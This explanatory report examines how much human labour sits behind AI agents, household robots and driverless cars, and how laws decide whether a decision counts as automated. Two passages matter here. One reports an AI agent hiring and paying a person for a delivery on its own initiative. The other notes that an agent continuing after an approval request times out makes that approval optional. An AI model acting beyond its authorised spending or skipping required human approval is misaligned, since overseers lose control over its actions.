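By late 2026 several companies were advertising their human workers. The Ukrainian news report *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026) describes three companies that use people for work that AI agents still do unreliably, especially phone calls. Dazzle, an assistant from former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, hands some jobs to contractors. In one case its AI confused a customer's broken window with a glass tabletop the customer also wanted to buy, and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit the window. The system flagged the job, and a person sorted it out within seconds. Mayer said the agent would have used an absurd amount of computing to do the same, if it had managed at all.

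Duckbill sells human help to companies that build AI agents. When an agent gets stuck, it can send the task to Duckbill, which divides it into small pieces for contract workers. Duckbill advertises more than 200 human operators, a price of $5 per resolved task and a full log of events. In Duckbill's *The Human API*, a sample log for a salon appointment labels each step "AI" or "HUMAN". The AI finds the salon. A person then calls, waits on hold for four minutes and books the appointment, which the AI confirms.

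This record was missing at Nate and Presto, though anyone using it still has to choose a unit for measuring human involvement. People perform three of those five steps, or one of three if the phone call counts as a single step. Measured by working time, they probably do nearly all of the work.

Duckbill's log goes to the company that built the agent, which might not tell the customer. Duckbill's marketing promises the company that "only yours will deliver the outcome", so the customer could easily credit the agent with the phone call. Disclosure can stop partway along a chain of suppliers, much as knowledge of Hi Auto's workers did.

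The assistant company Wajo AI also has people solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The website's records could then overstate human involvement, because they would show that a human passed the test even though an AI agent may do everything else during the visit.

An AI agent can also decide to hire people itself. Semafor reports that RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people for physical jobs, had more than 11,000 job advertisements. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This raised the human share of execution without increasing human direction-setting, because the agent decided that the delivery was needed.

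### Household robots with remote operators

Teleoperation has let companies show and sell household robots that cannot yet do most chores alone. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote operators helped Optimus robots serve drinks and chat with guests. A viewer could easily have credited the robots with the operators' skill.

The robot company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, Neo, in October 2025. Joanna Stern, a Wall Street Journal columnist who tried Neo, reported that a person controlled it throughout her demonstration. 1X told buyers they could schedule sessions in which a company operator wearing a virtual-reality headset would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Owners would have to agree to each session and could put parts of the home off limits.

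Such an operator does more than driverless-taxi support staff, who mostly advise a vehicle that drives itself. An operator steering a robot's arms can run only one robot at a time. If 1,000 owners each booked half an hour a day, the company would need 500 operator-hours daily, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Employing operators on that scale would cast doubt on a company's claim that its robots were nearly autonomous.

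The sessions also produce recordings from which the robot can learn, but they still count as operating labour.

### Ghost work

Research on this kind of labour predates current AI agents. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe people doing small online tasks that customers assume are done by software. For example, a worker checks whether an Uber driver's selfie matches the photo on file when the software can't decide. They argue that automation keeps creating such jobs, because each advance leads companies to attempt harder tasks, which bring new cases that software can't handle. The sociologist Antonio Casilli goes further in *Waiting for Robots*, arguing that automation largely moves work to poorly paid people out of sight instead of eliminating it. With Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, he divides the workers into trainers,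 who prepare data; verifiers, who check outputs; and imitators, who do what the customer thinks the AI is doing. Only the verifiers and imitators of a live service belong in a count of its operating labour. Paid hours can greatly understate how many people are standing by. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, only 30% said they were paid while no tasks were available. Casilli's broader claim is harder to sustain now that language models do many of the simple tasks themselves. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for such tasks, to new customers from 30 July 2026, as The Straits Times notes.

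### Human fallback as ordinary engineering

Companies that use hidden workers can reasonably argue that a well-designed system should have people behind it. Software fails on rare cases, and a person who takes them over protects the customer from a bad guess. Doing a task by hand at first also lets a new company find out whether anyone wants the service, and produces examples for training the software. Amazon made a version of this argument when it wrote that human reviewers are common in AI systems where high accuracy is important. On this view, relying on human workers misleads people only when a company conceals it.

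The enforcement cases are consistent with that. The SEC objected only to Presto's statements that its order-takers in the Philippines weren't needed, not to its use of them. Mayer's story about the tabletop also suggests that removing people can make a service worse and more expensive.

A company can admit that it uses people and still mislead. Presto's first correction was true, but readers could have thought that workers only fixed occasional mistakes, when they entered every order at most locations. A useful disclosure states how many tasks need a person and what that person does.

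Disclosure of human involvement also has to reach the people affected by it. An investor mainly needs to know what the workers cost, and can learn that from a filing that customers will never read. Duckbill plainly tells its own users, in *Your human + AI task execution engine*, that a trained specialist takes over when a task calls for a phone call or a negotiation. But if another company's assistant passes tasks to Duckbill, someone who asks that assistant to dispute a medical bill may not know Duckbill exists, and would have no reason to expect a stranger to read the claim.

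## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles also depend on people whom passengers never see, and regulators have counted human interventions in them for longer than in most fields. For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report human takeovers, until new rules replaced those reports in April 2026. The reports left out most of the help that driverless cars now receive.

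### Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

A safety driver sits in the car and takes the wheel if something goes wrong. A remote driver does some or all of the driving from elsewhere, in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the car's software keeps driving. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the state's definitions of the two remote roles.

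In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, replied that its specialists can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla said its operators can, as a last resort, take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, replied that it has no remote drivers. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training, so it was part of the cars' configured autonomy but did not affect their observed autonomy.

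### One request for help

Waymo's letter gives enough detail to follow a request from start to finish:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and asks for help. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. Some agents only check whether a car is clean or occupied, while others suggest paths around obstacles.
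3. The agent looks at the situation and answers. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way from Waymo's US centres and 250 from those abroad, and the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.
4. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers.
5. If advice does arrive, the car checks it against its surroundings and follows, delays or rejects it. In one example, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
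6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

This process produces at least three possible counts of human involvement. Suppose cars make 100 requests, resolve 80 themselves and receive answers to the other 20, and 12 of those answers change what the car does. The operator could report 100, 20 or 12 interventions. The count of 12 comes closest to measuring effective autonomy, because the other eight answers did not change what the car did.

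A remote assistant's advice can cause harm even though the car can reject it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The case shows that an assistant can change the outcome without driving the car, but one case can't show how often this happens.

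### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to report one when the technology failed or when safety required a person to take over. Their annual reports gave the location, the cause and who initiated each disengagement: the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. They also gave the miles that each car drove autonomously every month, from which journalists and companies calculated a popular score:

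Miles per disengagement = autonomous miles / disengagements

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, drove 831,040 miles in California in 2019 and recorded 68 disengagements, according to The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. That is one every 12,221 miles, compared with one every 13,219 for Waymo, which did about 8% better. However, chance alone could easily move a count of 68 up or down by eight, or 12%, so the two results were effectively a tie. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, gives the next year's figures as 29,944.69 for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise, which implies far more precision than the method had.

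A bigger problem was that each company, as The Robot Report points out, decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Suppose two companies each test identical cars for 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take control 100 times. One reports every takeover, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other reports only the ten it considers necessary for safety, which gives 10,000.

The regulation covered failures and any takeover needed for safety, but the California DMV's own *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes it as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies also chose their own roads, and an hour on an empty highway produces fewer difficult moments than an hour in central San Francisco. A company could improve its score by driving somewhere easier or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, though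 waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

The reports also left out remote assistance and commercial service. A car that asks a remote assistant for advice stays in autonomous mode, so it could receive help every mile and still report no disengagements. According to the California DMV's announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, which covers the year to November 2025, companies didn't have to report disengagements for driving under deployment permits. Waymo could therefore stop reporting disengagements for its cars once they began carrying paying passengers.

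### The rules since April 2026

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped disengagement reports because it found they offered little insight into safety. Companies had also lobbied for a narrower measure. The California State Assembly briefing lists what companies must report instead.

| Report | What a company has to count | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Testing and deployment |
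| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more | Testing |
| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

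None of these counts remote assistance. If an assistant suggests a path that frees a stuck car, the company has no immobilization to report, so better assistants can improve a company's record just as better software can. Failed assistance may appear in immobilization reports, which must list the efforts made to move the car before someone drove it. The system-failure report won't reveal much about driverless service because it depends on a test driver taking over.

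The rules require companies to identify their remote assistants to the California DMV, train them and make sure they can immobilize a car. Assistants need a valid driver's licence, which can be a foreign one. The DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* applies these requirements to commercial service as well as testing. The new rules don't change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

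### Cruise's three figures from 2023

The best public data on how often driverless cars need help is three years old and comes from Cruise, a robotaxi service that no longer exists. The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted on the mailing list Nexa (2023), that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. The report came after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023 and the company lost its permit for driverless operation.

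Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that remote assistants helped the cars 2% to 4% of the time. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces his comments and cites a spokesperson who said that the cars had an assistance session every four to five miles and that one assistant was on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

To some readers these figures seemed to contradict each other. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* told readers that a human-operated centre was "helping out pretty much all the time", while Cruise called the amount of help minimal. But the figures measure different things, and a fleet of 200 cars averaging 10 miles per hour could produce all of them:

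- **Staff.** At 1.5 workers per car, the fleet has 300 employees. One assistant per 15 to 20 cars means 10 to 13 on duty at once, or roughly 42 to 56 people working 40-hour weeks to cover every hour of the week. The other 250 or so could be cleaning, charging and maintaining the cars, which is broadly how Vogt explained the ratio.
- **Frequency.** A car that covers 4.5 miles between requests asks for help every 27 minutes.
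- **Time.** If sessions take up 2% to 4% of those 27 minutes, each lasts about 32 to 65 seconds. Between four and eight of the 200 cars are in a session at any moment, which 10 to 13 assistants could handle.

Vogt said that cars resolved many sessions before a person looked at them, so the time figure would overstate how long assistants spent helping cars. But it also leaves out the time they spent waiting. With one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise paid for three to four minutes of assistant time per hour of driving, while sessions took up only 1.2 to 2.4 minutes. Cruise said it employed more assistants than it needed on average so that it could handle bursts of requests.

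The numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong. Most came from Cruise, which lost its permit amid claims that it had misrepresented the October crash to regulators.

### Waymo's assistants and Tesla's monitors

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Dividing the fleet by the agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, more than double Cruise's ratio.

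Much of that apparent improvement may come from a difference in how the companies counted cars. Cruise counted driverless cars in operation, while Waymo's 3,000 includes any that were charging or parked. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 an hour. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 would be moving at once, or 23 per agent. At 10 miles per hour, there would be 34 per agent.

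The same figures give an upper limit on how much help the agents could have provided per ride. Seventy agents on duty all week supply 705,600 minutes, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, but enough to answer several short questions on every ride. Waymo hasn't published how many questions they answer.

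Tesla has published less. In its letter to Markey, it describes its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, as "fully autonomous" since June 2025 and says its remote operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, California, but doesn't say how many there are. It also doesn't mention that when the service opened, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor. Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026. In a car with a monitor, people supply 60 minutes of attention per hour of driving, excluding the remote staff's time. An outsider can't calculate the fleet's average without knowing how many of its miles had a monitor on board.

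### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey asked how often cars used remote assistance and in what proportion of sessions human input changed the driving plan. None of the seven companies gave either figure.

| Company | Answer on frequency | Something it did disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Assistants work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Confidential, and possibly misleading | Signal delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, and 500 at worst |
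| Motional | No rate | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions in 2022 to about 6% |
| Nuro | No rate | Signal delay of 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Skipped the question | Remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour |
| Waymo | Trade secret | About half of its agents work in the Philippines |
| Zoox | No rate | It puts fewer robotaxis on the road if assistants become too busy |

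Motional's figure is a share of requests, though it could be mistaken for a rate. If the cars got better at passing parked trucks but made many more requests of other kinds, the share would fall while the total number of requests rose.

Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only that number, but a poor reason to withhold how many requests people answered or how many answers changed the car's plan, which Markey had also requested. May Mobility's complaint that companies' figures aren't comparable is also fair, given what happened with disengagements, but a common definition would fix much of that.

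Markey's office emphasized signal delay, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. It cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A tenth of a second matters much less when a person is giving advice than when they are steering, and it is short compared with the seconds an assistant needs to understand the scene. The time from request to answer would be a more useful measure. Cruise said in 2023 that assistants answered over 98% of sessions within three seconds.

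The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. He was also working on a bill that would include reporting requirements.

### Why Tesla's consumer system stayed out of the reports

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving to ordinary car owners, who have to supervise it constantly, so it is driver assistance, or level 2 on the J3016 scale. California's former testing rules excluded systems that needed a person's "constant control or active monitoring" to keep driving, so Tesla did not have to report a disengagement when an owner grabbed the wheel to prevent a crash. The California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.7* (2025) marks that wording for deletion.

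The exclusion made legal sense because the owner was the driver, and the rules were for cars that might not need one. But it meant that a prototype that needed a takeover every 10,000 miles produced a public record of interventions, while a system that needed a person's constant attention did not, so a blank entry for Tesla's consumer cars was not evidence that their owners rarely intervened.

The replacement wording still depends on whether a vehicle can operate without a person's control or monitoring. The DMV has clarified that it may judge this from demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, so it doesn't have to accept a company's own label.

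The safety statistics Tesla publishes for the system itself depend partly on how long after disengagement a crash still counts. A letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether federal regulators have examined Tesla's use of a five-second window, when the federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If an owner takes over and crashes ten seconds later, the crash falls inside the federal window but outside Tesla's.

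### Measures that carry over to software agents

An AI agent that asks a person for help is much like a robotaxi that asks for remote assistance, and the agent's operator could report the same quantities.

| Measure | For robotaxis | For software agents | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per unit of work | Sessions per 1,000 miles | Human answers per 100 completed tasks | Easier work lowers it |
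| Human time | Assistant minutes per hour of driving | Minutes of human attention per hour of agent operation | A faster agent raises it without needing more help per task |
| Staff per system | Assistants on duty per car in service | People on duty per running agent | Idle agents in the denominator lower it |
| No answer | Share of unanswered requests after which the car stops safely | Share after which the agent waits, gives up or proceeds anyway | A quiet week may include no unanswered requests |

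The first three measures are best read together. Cruise's figure of one session every few miles sounded alarming and its figure of 2% to 4% of the time sounded trivial, but only the two together gave the length of a session. Staff per system then shows how much spare capacity there is, much as a fan-out estimate does.

The last row describes what the system does when the people are unavailable. Aurora says that a truck that gets no response would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and the company may send someone to help. These designs are sensible for one vehicle, but many vehicles can need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Waymo later explained that many of the cars had sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark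 traffic lights, and that the surge had created a backlog. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

California now requires driverless vehicle companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, but the rule sets no deadline for responding to requests for help from the vehicles. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 1 July.

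Software agents can face the same surge if a supplier changes a form and a thousand agents get stuck on it in the same minute. They may also have no safe way to stop, as a vehicle does when it pulls over. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another could leave both unusable. If it instead continues without an answer after a time limit, the required approval has become optional. An operator can find out what its agents would do by leaving some requests unanswered in a test environment, including a large batch at once.

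## How laws separate automated decisions from human ones

California's rules for driverless cars require companies to count particular events. Many other laws classify each decision as either automated or human and attach duties to the automated ones. A court applying such a law can't rule that a decision was "mostly automated", so it has to determine how much a person must do for a decision to count as human, and what evidence would show that the person did it.

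### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour.

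Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's example of a decision with a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

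A decision falls outside Article 22 when a person takes a real part in making it. Human review afterwards, on request, is only a safeguard, and the original decision still counts as automated. An operator's appeals desk is therefore not proof that people make its decisions.

The test applies to each decision separately. Suppose a lender's staff properly consider 900 of 1,000 loan applications and software refuses the other 100. The unreviewed share is only 10%, but all 100 refusals fall under Article 22.

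Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. The lender therefore couldn't avoid the article by paying a clerk to click "refuse" 100 times, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

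This comes close to a test of effective autonomy, but most of the evidence would come from the organisation itself. Under the guidelines, it should record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the risks of its data processing. A job description can show that reviewers have authority, and a training record can suggest that they are competent, but neither shows whether they actually influence decisions. To judge that, a regulator would need to know what reviewers did with the software's results. The guidelines don't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must override the software.

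### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a bank a low score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would have no duty to explain the score's logic, and the bank wouldn't know it.

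The relevant measure here is how closely outcomes follow the score. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 196 of the 200 with low scores and, for unrelated reasons, 240 of the 800 with adequate scores. The 98% refusal rate among people with low scores is the figure that resembles the finding about SCHUFA. Across all applications, the score predicts the outcome in 756 cases, or about 76%, which makes the bank's staff look fairly independent. The court didn't say what percentage is enough, so a bank that refused 70% of low scorers would be a harder case.

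The credit bureau has the duty, but only the bank knows how often it departs from the score. A bureau could therefore be breaking the law because its customers don't exercise judgment, even if it honestly believes they do.

People affected by a decision have some power to obtain evidence. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. According to Rijo, a company that claims its method is a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. But the duty to explain applies to automated decisions, so an operator that declares a decision human can withhold the explanation, which might have shown the decision was automated, until someone challenges the declaration.

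### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam appeal court

One such challenge reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that employees on a risk team in Kraków had investigated the software's alerts and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court concluded that the Uber employees' involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the employees hadn't spoken to the drivers before deactivating them.

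The ruling required the company to prove its claim of human involvement. The court wanted evidence that the employees who approved deactivations could judge a fraud allegation and had heard the accused person's side. A log with an employee's name beside each deactivation would not have shown this, though it would have satisfied an auditor who counted approvals. The court did not measure how often employees rejected the software's fraud flags.

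In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about allocating work. The legal test is harder to apply to these decisions than to a dismissal. Losing one ride hardly affects a driver, but losing one in five because of a score has a large effect over a month. An analyst who assessed each allocation separately would miss that effect.

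### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU privacy regulators, Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

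Reports of the decision, which the authority announced in August 2026, differ in how they describe human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, writes that no person assessed the cases before drivers lost their income. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) refers to a lack of "adequate human review", which could mean that people reviewed the cases badly. The authority had to establish how the software worked and, if people were involved, also assess their work, as the Amsterdam court did. The EDPB's summary supports Rijo's account, since it describes the decisions as "fully automated".

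Uber's account of its Kraków team may still be true, because the two cases involved different drivers and Uber may have handled some kinds of deactivation differently from others. The authority hasn't published how many drivers were affected, so outsiders can't calculate what share of Uber's deactivations were fully automatic.

Rijo calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, just under half the legal maximum. A nominal reviewer would have cost Uber far less, so regulators have a reason to examine reviewers closely.

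### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 still had its original wording in early December 2026, but the EU was negotiating a new version. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have clarified that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the decision.

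EU governments, which negotiate through the Council, were more cautious. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed an early Council draft because the draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) rewrote the article but kept both the word "solely" and the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), who supports looser rules, reports in the critique *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the clarification about contracts survived only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage.

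The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. An item from 17 November on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the changes to the GDPR as planned.

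The clarification about contracts could discourage false claims of human review. A lender that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pretend that a clerk makes them, though it would still have to offer human intervention on request. Barczentewicz says the May draft would also have the EDPB specify criteria for decisions based on profiling, and he objects to giving regulators that role. Clearer criteria would at least make false claims of human review easier to identify.

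### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

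The UK thus put into law what the EU left to guidelines, but it also loosened the restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, a nominal reviewer therefore now helps a British company avoid some safeguards rather than a ban.

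The Act also lets a minister make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having, or not having, meaningful human involvement. These regulations could spare companies and courts a lot of argument, but they could also reclassify thousands of decisions from "automated" to "human" at once, without people doing any more of the work.

Older AI guidance from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, gives a better idea of the evidence the regulator might want. It recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

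The ICO hadn't finished updating its guidance for the new law by mid-November. Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO was also collecting evidence about AI agents until 20 November for a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). One open question is which organisation is responsible when an agent acts, which must be settled before asking whether that organisation's staff were meaningfully involved.

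### California's three requirements for a reviewer

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A company that uses it must notify people in advance, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

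Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if the company uses its output to decide without human involvement. For a reviewer's work to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

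These are the most concrete requirements in any of the privacy laws discussed here, and each one suggests a different check. An examiner could ask a reviewer to explain what a score of 62 means. Approval times and the contents of the reviewer's screen would help show whether the reviewer analyzed anything. To test authority, the examiner could look for cases where someone overruled the software and check whether the change took effect. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it, probably fails the third requirement.

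A reviewer could meet all three requirements without changing an outcome. A reviewer who understands the score and reads the file, but defers to the software because of automation bias, has still analysed the output. The law treats that decision as human, even though the software's effective autonomy could be almost complete. A regulator would need something like a seeded-flaw test to detect this.

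The final rules are also narrower than an earlier draft, which would have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Without that wording, one qualified reviewer can take a tool outside the rules even if its score is the main reason for every decision.

### New York City's weighting test

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

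The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer could therefore have an expert read every application and still fall under the law, because the test is how much weight the tool's output gets.

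The table compares what happens under each law when an employer's software scores job applicants, assuming that the law applies to the applicant and that California's rules have taken effect.

| Arrangement | EU | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below a set score | Automated | Automated | Covered |
| A recruiter clicks "reject" for each low score without reading the application | Automated | Automated | Covered |
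| A qualified recruiter reads everything but gives the score the most weight | Depends on how strongly the recruiter relies on the score | Human | Covered |
| A qualified recruiter reads everything and gives the interview slightly more weight than the score | Probably human | Human | Not covered |

An employer can also change whether New York City's law applies by describing its criteria differently. Suppose the score counts for 40% of a hiring decision, the interview for 30% and work experience for 30%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer combines the other two into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the score no longer has the most weight, even though the employer still chooses candidates the same way. The unreviewed share has the same weakness, because an analyst can change it by splitting or bundling decisions.

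Compliance audits suggest, but can't prove, that employers often use this freedom. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that their tool didn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. The investigators couldn't tell which, because employers don't have to file an explanation.

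The official checks were not much more informative. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. The department had mostly waited for complaints, and received two in about two years. So few complaints are unsurprising, since an applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell how much weight a score had.

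### Tests for traders and telephone diallers

Financial regulators and American courts faced the same classification problem earlier. Their solutions went in nearly opposite directions.

EU financial law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Firms that trade this way must notify regulators and maintain controls to prevent disorderly trading. Under the detailed rules, trading meets this definition if a computer makes decisions at any of several stages, from generating an order to executing it. A trader who decides to buy 10,000 shares and lets software choose when to buy them is doing algorithmic trading, even though a person made the most important decision.

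This makes a nominal human much less useful to a firm, because adding a click at one stage doesn't take the firm out of the category if software still decides something at another. The category therefore includes operations where people set much of the direction, so it would be a poor measure of how much people contribute. It works as a safety rule because software that controls only the timing of orders can still disrupt a market.

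The law also has a stricter category for high-frequency trading, defined partly by message rates. One threshold is an average of at least two messages per second for a single financial instrument on a trading venue. The venue can count messages without asking the firm how involved its traders are. But the count measures speed, so it would miss a fully automated strategy that traded once an hour.

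In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls made with an automatic dialling system. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, had described the basic function of such a system as dialling "without human intervention". Some debt collectors responded by using "clicker agents", workers who clicked to start each call, and the system connected anyone who answered to a different employee.

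In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal court in Florida held that a system of this kind was not an automatic dialler because a person had to start each call. Several other courts agreed. The courts needed to know only whether the system could place a call without a click. They didn't require the worker to consider whether the company should call that number.

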